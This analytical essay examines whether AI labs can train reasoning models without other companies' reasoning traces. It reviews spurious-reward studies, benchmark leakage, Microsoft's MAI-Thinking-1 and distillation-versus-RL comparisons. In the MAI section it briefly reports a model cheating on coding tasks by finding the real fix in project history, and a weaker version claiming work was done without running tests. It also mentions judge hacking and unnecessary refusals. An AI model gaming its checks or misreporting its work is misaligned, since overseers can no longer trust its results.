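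Shao and colleagues identified part of the explanation. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. But this can't explain all of the gain from random rewards. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%, and that increase is only a little over half of the gain.

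In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. The rewards favour no answer on average, so their effects should cancel out, but GRPO's clipping prevents this by limiting how much an update can raise a token's probability. With the common limit of a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. Over many updates, the model becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

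The same rewards improved models outside the Qwen family much less. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models made large gains only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check results from Qwen models on other model families.

This weakens Tunstall's argument from replications, because many of them, including the one by Hu and colleagues, used Qwen models. It matters less for R1-Zero itself, which started from a different base model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10 points, while R1-Zero gained 62. The two models are too different for a precise comparison, but an effect like the one in Qwen would have to be about six times as large to account for R1-Zero's gain.

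A more recent experiment suggests that Qwen models are less unusual than they first seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the prompts had no correct answer to reward, the training can only have strengthened a way of responding that the model had already learned.

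These experiments show that an ability was present before reinforcement learning, but not where it came from. The Python-style solutions could have come from human programmers, another company's model or one of Alibaba's own.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

Some of Qwen's improvement may come from memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. The simplest explanation is that Qwen's training data included many of the questions. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

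The AIME results of Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the 2024 exam, training with random rewards produced two-thirds of the gain from correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, which is too recent for any of their models to have seen, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math on questions from sources missing from Alibaba's list of the model's training data, which partly defends experiments on these models. But this only shows that the questions used for reinforcement learning were new to the model. If the test questions had leaked, training on other problems could still make the model better at recalling them.

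Leaks may not fully explain the gains from random rewards either. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a rival account, in which stronger models benefit from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test, and the clipping bias is too small to matter. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Leaked questions are a minor concern for R1-Zero, because it also did well on the Chinese olympiad held after its base model's data ends. DeepSeek also says it removed about six million texts from its mathematical pre-training data because they overlapped with test material, and took its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions before 2023.

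### How much did the base models already know?

Leaving leaks aside, base models do seem to arrive with a good deal of mathematical ability, and researchers can easily credit it to reinforcement learning by mistake. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using several question templates. With suitable training questions, the model always ended up at about 40%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Its starting score, however, was 33.1% with no template and 7.9% with the one DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A researcher could therefore report a gain of 7 points or 32 points for much the same final model. Most of the larger gain is recovery from an unsuitable template. (DeepSeek-V3-Base has the opposite tendency: DeepSeek's template makes it more likely to answer the question.)

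Liu and colleagues also trained the same model only on grade-school arithmetic problems, using Alibaba's template, and its accuracy on much harder tests nearly doubled. The training must have reinforced habits that let the model use what it already knew, because easy word problems can't have taught it competition mathematics.

Reinforcement learning does little to improve a base model that is weak at mathematics. The small Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained barely improved until they pre-trained it further on mathematical text.

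DeepSeek's early failures may have a similar cause. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As the responses got longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores never improved meaningfully. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, so DeepSeek attributed the success to size. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which was as small as one of the models that had failed, did improve. Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, which suggests that the content of pre-training matters as well as size.

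So a follower needs a base model that has read a lot of mathematics, but we can't tell from these studies whether any of that mathematics has to come from AI. DeepSeek says its base model saw a large volume of reasoning in its mathematical and programming data, but doesn't separate what people wrote from what models wrote. The further pre-training that helped Llama used material from the web, where the two aren't separated either. To find out whether the AI-written text matters, a lab would have to train two base models on the same data, one with the AI-written pages and one without them, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Without running that experiment, a lab can still try to keep AI text out of pre-training, as Microsoft AI (2026) did with MAI-Thinking-1.

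Indirect evidence suggests that human text was the main source. DeepSeek-V3-Base was already better at the AIME than GPT-4o, and it checked its own work, which models like GPT-4o seldom did. It could have learned both from human text, in which people make mistakes, notice them and start again. AI-written answers probably made the base model somewhat better at producing tidy solutions, and reinforcement learning somewhat cheaper as a result, but nothing in these experiments suggests that R1-Zero would have failed without them.

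### Would a pause remove the AI text?

A pause would not remove AI-written pages from the web or delete the copies labs have already collected. A follower could still train new base models on this material, and its existing base models would keep whatever they had learned.

Followers have also added to the supply of reasoning traces online. DeepSeek published R1's parameters in January 2025, so anyone can generate its traces in bulk and post them. A base model trained on more recent web pages may well have learned from long reasoning traces, but many of those could have come from DeepSeek rather than OpenAI.

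If the leaders paused releases of better models but kept selling their existing ones, people would keep posting outputs, but the quality of those outputs would stop rising. A follower whose base models improve mainly because the AI text on the web improves would then slow down. The slowdown would be gradual, because labs need time to collect new pages and train on them.

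## Has any lab kept other companies' models out of the whole process?

Microsoft has tried to keep other companies' models out of the whole process. In June 2026 its AI division announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained "without distillation from third party models", according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). DeepSeek had kept other models out of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning but not its base model. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes in detail an attempt to keep them out of both.

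### A corpus without AI text

Microsoft first pre-trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Code made up 55% of the training tokens, science and engineering 16%, general web text 15% and mathematics 5%, and the rest came from books, PDFs and other languages.

The team did not use language models to write any of this text. It also avoided open training datasets and blocked Hugging Face, where researchers share many of them. This left it with about 300 billion tokens of good mathematics, which it repeated five times on average. A lab that allows synthetic data could have used a model to write more.

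Most of the web pages came from Microsoft's own crawl of 1.2 trillion pages. Filtering out policy violations, adult content and similar material left 794 billion, and removing exact and near duplicates left about 190 billion. To remove AI-written text, Microsoft scored pages with its own detection model, inspected sites by hand and dropped whole domains that contained a lot of it. When the team used a language model to extract text from a page, the model could only keep or delete passages, not add its own words.

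Microsoft's mid-training added another 3.55 trillion tokens. The company reused its pre-training corpus, raised science and mathematics to 35% of the mix, and favoured PDFs that contain analysis over those that only list facts. The Olmo 3 team, by contrast, included reasoning traces from OpenAI's models at this stage.

Leaving out AI text did not obviously weaken the base model. Microsoft AI measured how well several base models predict unfamiliar text, in bits per byte (lower is better). On worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems, MAI-Base-1 scored 0.384, Moonshot's similarly sized Kimi-K2 scored 0.385, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.379. But Microsoft had commissioned the solutions from vendors that employ human experts, so a model trained on human writing may have an advantage at predicting them.

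### Reinforcement learning from a standing start

Microsoft began reinforcement learning from the mid-trained model, using the prompt template DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero. Microsoft says the model had never been trained on reasoning traces. The main difficulty was keeping training stable for thousands of steps.

Microsoft kept GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same problem but changed the limits on how far each update can move the model. One change controls entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is too low, the model's attempts all look alike and it stops finding better approaches. Too much entropy makes training unstable. The upper clipping limit affects this because it controls how quickly an unlikely token can become likely, so Microsoft made that limit adjust itself. It held the probability ratio ρ between

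1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) + k.

With ε at 0.6, the limits start at 0.4 and 2.5. After each step, k rises by 0.25 if entropy is below its target and falls by 0.25 if entropy is above it, staying between 0 and 2.5. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 1% when the model wrote it, then before clipping takes effect, training can raise that probability to 2.5% when k is 0 and to 5% when k is 2.5.

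The other change covers a case that ordinary clipping misses, when text from a bad attempt has become more probable. Suppose a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58 and one of its tokens is now 1,000 times as probable as when the model wrote it. That token contributes −580 to the objective and can outweigh everything else. Microsoft capped this probability ratio at 50 for all tokens, which limits the contribution to −29, and saw fewer spikes in the size of its updates.

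Microsoft also selected problems by difficulty. The model attempted each one 16 times, and Microsoft kept only the problems where between 5% and 80% of attempts succeeded. Those problems then got a full group of 128 attempts. Microsoft had more than five million science and mathematics problems to draw on, compared with about 80,000 problems of all kinds for R1-Zero.

### Using its own traces

Early runs sometimes collapsed because the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities, and the errors built up. Going back to a saved copy of the model often didn't help, because the damage had started long before anyone could see it.

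To recover, Microsoft collected about a million correct traces from the failed run, fine-tuned a mid-trained model on them and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It calls this self-distillation. Traces from several late points in a run worked better than those from the final point alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Microsoft also used the method to carry progress over to newer base models.

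Self-distillation matters for followers because these traces serve the same purpose as cold-start data. A lab has to train a model to reason without starting examples only once. After that, each of its models can supply examples for the next, even if the lab has no access to a frontier model.

Microsoft used the same technique to combine three specialist models, each trained separately by reinforcement learning:

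- one for science, mathematics and competitive programming
- one for software engineering and the use of tools
- one for helpfulness and safety.

It fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three, then ran a short final round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals.

The software specialist goes well beyond DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from public GitHub projects. It found 4.87 million that were linked to a described issue and met its other criteria, and turned 265,617 of them into tasks with a working environment and reliable tests. The model still cheated in some cases, such as by searching a project's history for the real fix, so the team deleted the later history, restricted internet access and restored altered test files before grading.

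MAI-Thinking-1 solves 73.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result shows that a lab can train a model to be strong at software engineering without using a frontier model's traces, if it can build enough tasks.

### How the reasoning changed

In an appendix, Microsoft AI compares traces from weaker and stronger versions of the model. The answer to one 2024 AIME problem is the sum of three values of k. The weaker version guesses values using numbers in the question and answers 704. The stronger one derives the candidates 8, 32, 200 and 512, then checks whether each meets the condition that x must be positive. It rejects 512 and correctly answers 240.

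On a problem about placing chips on a grid, the stronger version checks its general argument on a one-square grid and finds a special case. In software tasks, the stronger version runs the tests, while the weaker one only rereads its changes before reporting that the work is done.

These are hand-picked examples with no counts, so they illustrate the change without measuring it. They also don't show that reinforcement learning created the habit of self-checking. The weaker version also writes "Wait" before reaching 704, but only to check its addition of the wrong numbers. As with R1-Zero, the habit may come from pre-training.

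### How it compares with other models

Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers, so the test conditions may differ. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the developer gave no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | — | — | — |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | — | — | — | 96.4 | — |
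| HMMT February 2026, a harder mathematics contest | 84.9 | — | — | — | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | — | — | — | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | — | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, harder software tasks | 52.8 | — | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

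The 2025 AIME took place before the cutoff for Microsoft's web data, so the model may have trained on its solutions. The 2026 exam took place after the cutoff for the web pages, PDFs and code, and the model scored only 2.5 points lower on it, so memorised answers probably account for little of the 2025 score.

MAI-Thinking-1 is capable but trails the leading models. It beats Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, on one of the four tests where both have scores. In Microsoft's blind comparison on 1,276 everyday tasks, raters preferred it to Sonnet by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. It also scores below Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 on every test in the table where those models have scores.

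That gap doesn't show that the lack of frontier outputs held Microsoft's model back. It was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, while Moonshot and DeepSeek had built several, and DeepSeek V4 is larger. Terminal-Bench is particularly weak evidence because Microsoft had not trained its model on such tasks.

### Where other models came in

"Without distillation" is a narrower claim than it may sound. Bouchard (2026) points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that Microsoft used synthetic data during reinforcement learning, including its own model's traces and artificial environments. Microsoft also used other companies' models for several tasks in the project, and it does not name the models used for some of the most important tasks.

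| Job | Model | What it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding similar documents and helping to score web pages for quality | Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | A preference for some human text over other human text |
| Judging web pages about programming | Alibaba's Qwen3-30B | The same |
| Extracting, rewriting and checking problems; building software environments | Not named | The content and wording of tasks |
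| Grading attempts during reinforcement learning | Not named, except for a reward model that Microsoft trained itself | Judgements about what makes a good response |
| Grading answers on some benchmarks | OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little, unless the scores guided training decisions |

The Qwen models could only influence which pages Microsoft kept. The unnamed graders matter more because, if they were GPT or Claude models, MAI-Thinking-1 learned partly from frontier outputs even though it never imitated a frontier model's text.

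How much that would matter depends on the subject. In mathematics, the grader mostly compares a final answer with a known one, which a modest model can do. Helpfulness, style and safety have no answer key, so the grader's own preferences shape the result. Microsoft also trained a reward model on human preferences, which shows that a lab can pay people to do part of this work.

GPT-5-mini was Microsoft's default judge for science and mathematics benchmarks. The judge's published prompt includes examples meant to make the judge harder to "hack", which is mainly a concern when a model trains against a judge. This hints that Microsoft also used the prompt in training, but it doesn't show which model was the judge there.

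Text from OpenAI's models may also have reached MAI-Thinking-1 through Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which has long relied on those models. Microsoft took some of its training prompts from Copilot conversations. If those prompts included earlier turns, some contained OpenAI's text. Microsoft would have given MAI-Thinking-1 that text as context without training it to reproduce the text, so the effect was probably small.

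According to Microsoft, its model learned to reason without traces from frontier models. But its account doesn't establish that Microsoft could have done all the surrounding work without those models.

### Can anyone certify data as free of AI text?

Some AI text almost certainly got through. Microsoft's web data runs to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, whose traces anyone could post online. Removing whole domains gets rid of sites full of machine-written articles, but it misses a chatbot's answer pasted into an otherwise human forum.

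Microsoft does not publish an error rate for its detector, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. If 10% of the web text was AI-written and the filters caught 95% of it, about 0.55% of the remaining text would still be AI-written. That would be about 25 billion of the 4.5 trillion general web tokens used in training. If one in a thousand of those 25 billion tokens belonged to a reasoning trace, the training data would contain 2,500 traces of 10,000 tokens each.

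DeepSeek used a similar number as cold-start data for R1 and fine-tuned on them directly. Microsoft's would have been scattered through 30 trillion tokens of other material, so their influence would have been much weaker, though nobody has measured it.

Model output is harder to rule out in the code than in the web pages. Code makes up more than half of the corpus and runs to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants. Microsoft AI filtered out files generated by ordinary software, but it describes no test for code written by an AI model. It also notes that GitHub holds many copies of nearly every benchmark, typically with solutions and model-generated text. The company's limit of 30,000 characters per file will have excluded some large collections of traces, but short answers and AI-written comments could still be included.

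Outsiders can't check any of this, because Microsoft has not released the corpus or a full list of its sources. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* leaves the entry for a public data summary blank. It also gives July 2025 as the training cut-off, although the technical report lists web pages from September 2025 and books from as late as March 2026.

A lab that wanted certainty could train only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That would exclude almost all chatbot writing, but the model would have no information about recent events or software. To exclude only reasoning traces, a cut-off before o1's release in September 2024 would be enough. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math met that condition, so it is cleaner evidence about reasoning traces than MAI-Thinking-1, though the resulting model was much weaker.

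### Mistral's earlier attempt

The French company Mistral had already trained a reasoning model without another model's traces. Its report *Magistral* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.8% to 73.6%, about the level of o1. Microsoft later cited Mistral as one of its sources for setting separate upper and lower clipping limits.

Magistral supports the case that reinforcement learning can produce most of the improvement in reasoning, even at Mistral, which has far less money than Microsoft. It is weaker evidence that a lab can do without other companies' models entirely. Mistral started from Mistral Medium 3, a finished chat model already trained to follow instructions, and has not published that model's training data. The data could have included answers from other companies' models, or even reasoning traces, since Mistral released the model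 after both o1 and R1.

### What it took

MAI-Thinking-1 came out 21 months after o1, and Microsoft built it with resources that few followers have. Microsoft pre-trained the base model on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. It reports losing 51 hours, or 10% of the run, which implies that the run took about three weeks, or 4.2 million GPU hours. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of the newer GB300 chips, compared with the 512 H800s DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

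Besides the final runs, Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose its data mix and built several earlier generations of the base model. It also licensed books and journals and converted hundreds of millions of PDFs into text.

Bouchard sees three drawbacks to starting without another model's traces: extra work to stabilise reinforcement learning, an emphasis on science and code in mid-training, and early spikes in pre-training loss. The point about reinforcement learning is convincing. The point about mid-training is doubtful, because labs that do use traces also emphasise science and code. The point about the spikes looks wrong, since Microsoft links them to coding data that overloaded a few parts of the network.

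Microsoft continues to build its own base models. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the company pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 GB200s. That is about 14.6 million GPU hours, three and a half times as many as MAI-Base-1 took.

MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that a rich follower can get close to frontier models in mathematics and software without imitating them. Microsoft's model trailed the best score on every test in the table, so it is not evidence that such a lab could overtake the frontier.

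A poorer follower couldn't copy the whole project, but it wouldn't need to, because much of Microsoft's spending went on cleaning and licensing data to a standard that a lab cut off from frontier models wouldn't have to meet. Such a lab would still have its existing base models and data, and traces from its own earlier models. It would need enough computing power for reinforcement learning and enough people to build tasks and reliable graders.

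MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't show whether a poorer lab could do that fast enough to keep up. Microsoft did not publish a matching run that started from a frontier model's traces, so we can't tell how many of its chips, or of those 21 months, such traces would have saved.

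## What do frontier reasoning traces save a follower?

DeepSeek ran the comparison that Microsoft didn't, though on a much smaller model. It trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no example traces. It fine-tuned another copy on the roughly 800,000 samples it had collected for R1, without reinforcement learning. These are the results in *DeepSeek-R1*, with R1's own scores for reference.

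| Test | Reinforcement learning only (%) | Fine-tuning on R1's samples (%) | R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The copy trained on R1's samples scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on the AIME, and took far less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the samples total about 4 billion tokens, which is tiny next to a pre-training run. The other copy had to generate about five million attempts of its own. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn from their own attempts and may still not match distilled ones.

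This doesn't show that a follower needs traces for its best model, because the student had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the teacher. R1-Zero, trained from a base model the teacher's size, scored above 70% on the AIME with reinforcement learning alone. A follower would start its best model from a base of that size, so it should expect to lose much less by training without a teacher.

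Mistral ran a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller difference. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral's distilled version averaged 60.71 across a set of benchmarks and its version trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.91, a gap of 1.80 points. DeepSeek's equivalent versions averaged 71.55 and 58.45, a gap of 13.10 points. The labs used different tests, so only the gaps are comparable. Mistral's gap might be smaller because its teacher was weaker than R1 or because its student could already follow instructions.

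### Why a better start saves compute

Traces save the most on problems the model almost never solves, where most groups of attempts contain no success for GRPO to learn from.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem 0.1% of the time. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999^16) of containing a success, so the lab has to generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one it can learn from. If fine-tuning on cold-start traces first raises the success rate to 5%, the chance per group rises to 56% (1 − 0.95^16), and the lab needs fewer than two groups. At R1-Zero's rough cost of four cents per attempt, each useful group costs about $40 without the traces and a little over $1 with them.

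The advantage shrinks quickly as problems get easier. At DeepSeek-V3-Base's average success rate on the AIME, most groups already contain a success, so a better start can't save many groups. The advantage is also temporary, because a lab that gets its model to a 5% success rate by a slower method has the same odds as a lab that used traces.

A model may need very few traces to get started. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was enough to turn it into a reasoning model. Twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, so they must mainly have shown the model a way of working that let it use what it already knew.

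### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what is there?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods largely just make a model's existing abilities more reliable. If reinforcement learning can do no more than this, a follower without traces can't get past the limits of its base model, however much it spends on training.

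They compared pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, at small and large values of k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its reasoning boundary. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 2%. If training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from above 99% to 50%.

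Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, gave similar results.

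A model with hundreds of tries might guess some of the answers. To check, the team read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on the AIME. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. The results were the same on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's samples beat its base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation from a teacher can give a student new ways of reasoning, unlike reinforcement learning as labs currently do it.

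The evidence for that contrast is thin, though. It comes from one student model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved a great deal when Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards. The comparison was also uneven, because the distilled model had learned from hundreds of thousands of samples from a far larger model, while Liu and colleagues had trained the other model for 27 hours on eight GPUs.

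### The replies

One reply is that the total hides real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary reinforcement learning, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had previously solved only rarely.

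Their explanation follows from the formula for pass@k. If a model gets one attempt in eight right, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it still narrows the range of the model's outputs, which can make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. Most updates in a normal training run are of this kind.

Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems with no successes in eight attempts, which give GRPO no training signal. Their method gives each wrong attempt a penalty that doesn't depend on the group's average, which pushes the model away from approaches that fail. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 53.3% (16 problems) for the base model, 46.7% (14) after ordinary GRPO, and 63.3% (19) after training with their method. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the differences amount to a few problems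 on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the half of this account about losses. The training method it proposes helps mostly by preserving the model's ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues looked at the wrong problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) built small models from scratch so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. They trained these 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them further with GRPO on problems of various lengths.

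- On problems within the original range, pass@1 improved but pass@128 didn't, just as Yue and colleagues had found.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the original range, by up to 42 points.
- Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was too hard to produce gains like these.

Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that base models have already seen in bulk, so they leave little room for training to extend what the models can solve. Zhang and colleagues also found that, with total compute held equal, adding a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Programs generated all of the problems and solutions, so none of the gain came from a frontier model's traces.

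Training length may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work, along the lines of the ProRL project, in which longer and carefully controlled runs expanded the boundary. The paper's own method has three rounds. In each, the researchers found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on only 20 teacher traces for such problems, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

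*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It distinguishes between lacking the individual skills a solution needs and lacking the ability to combine them. In experiments on three small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every skill, because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined solutions, reinforcement learning worked again.

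The dispute therefore seems to be more about when reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities than about whether it can. Reinforcement learning needs problems the model can only just solve, and training on traces is one way to bring harder problems within the model's reach.

### Covering many solutions or settling on one

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (ICML 2026) directly compares reinforcement learning with distillation. It reports that reinforcement learning improves single-attempt accuracy more, but that distillation expands the reasoning boundary more efficiently.

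The explanation is that distillation penalises a student for neglecting any of the teacher's methods, while reinforcement learning does not. The distillation loss is −log S(y), where S(y) is the probability the student gives the teacher's text y, so it grows as that probability falls. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student gives one of them a probability of only 0.1%, each example of that method adds 6.9 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 50%. The student therefore has to learn both. Reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward, so a model can settle on whichever method works slightly more often and drop the other.

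*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports a matching pattern in models' reasoning, where fine-tuning increases the variety of correct solutions and reinforcement learning reduces the number of wrong ones. This is a good reason to fine-tune first. A follower that fine-tunes on a leader's traces starts with a wider set of solutions, and its own reinforcement learning then makes them reliable.

DeepSeek's comparison seems to contradict the finding about single attempts, since its distilled model scored higher on pass@1. The most likely reason is that the teacher, R1, was so much stronger than a 32-billion-parameter model could become by itself that imitating R1 worked better.

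### Slower substitutes

A lab without a frontier model can make hard problems reachable in several other ways.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on problems a model can solve can help it solve ones it previously couldn't, because gains in accuracy on each step compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step solution only 1.2% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time.

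*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a small Qwen model. The model had to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each, and at first it never succeeded. Four reinforcement learning methods, including some designed for sparse rewards, failed completely. When the researchers added an equal number of networks with five branches of five points each to the training data, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

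The easier problems must be chosen carefully, because a model can learn the wrong method from them. Training on networks with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and stop, while training on networks with very short branches taught it to look the answer up without searching. Without ready-made traces, a lab needs time and expertise to find a suitable series of increasingly hard problems for each kind of task.

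**Partial credit can help when full success is rare.** *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a base model never solved. Researchers first rewarded the model for the share of unit tests its code passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose sharply until the model solved nearly all of the tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewarding intermediate progress raised a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, after rewarding only full success had failed.

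This seems to conflict with Prakash and Buvanesh, who tried step-by-step rewards without success. But two of their methods scored a step by whether attempts that continued from it reached the right answer, so every step scores zero if no attempt does. Unit tests measure progress directly, so they work even before any attempt fully succeeds.

Rejection sampling, in which a lab keeps only its own model's correct attempts, needs no teacher but can be slow when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, collecting 3,000 correct traces takes about three million attempts. At four cents each, those attempts would cost $120,000, though probably less in practice because early attempts tend to be short. That is more than 3,000 answers from an API would cost, but any lab that can pre-train a large model can afford it. The lab also pays only once if it reuses the traces for later models, as Microsoft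 did.

Paying people to write solutions may be less effective than it sounds. The study that produced a reasoning model from 20 machine-written traces also tested traces by human annotators, which gave worse results even after several rounds of editing. People usually write down a finished argument and leave out the false starts, which may be what the model needs to see. However, the comparison covers only fine-tuning, and a lab that went on to reinforcement learning might lose less by using human-written traces.

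### How much compute do traces save?

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training on frontier outputs might let a lab reach similar capabilities with several times less compute. It based the estimate on three comparisons and called the evidence weak.

- **R1 and its students.** Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on R1's samples gave scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH the apparent saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considers such a large difference between benchmarks suspicious.
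- **Olmo 3.** It outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit.
- **OpenAI's mini models.** Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models that OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model did much worse on some tests.

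These comparisons measure different things: pre-training compute, tokens and parameters. None compares two large models from the same lab, one trained on frontier traces and one trained without them. The mini models are also a poor guide to what an outsider can do, because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models.

DeepSeek's paper describes training R1's student models by ordinary fine-tuning on text, which a follower could also do with the outputs of a model that displays its reasoning. This makes the evidence more relevant than Epoch AI suggests. A note to its essay says the students learned from R1's full token probabilities, which an API customer wouldn't get.

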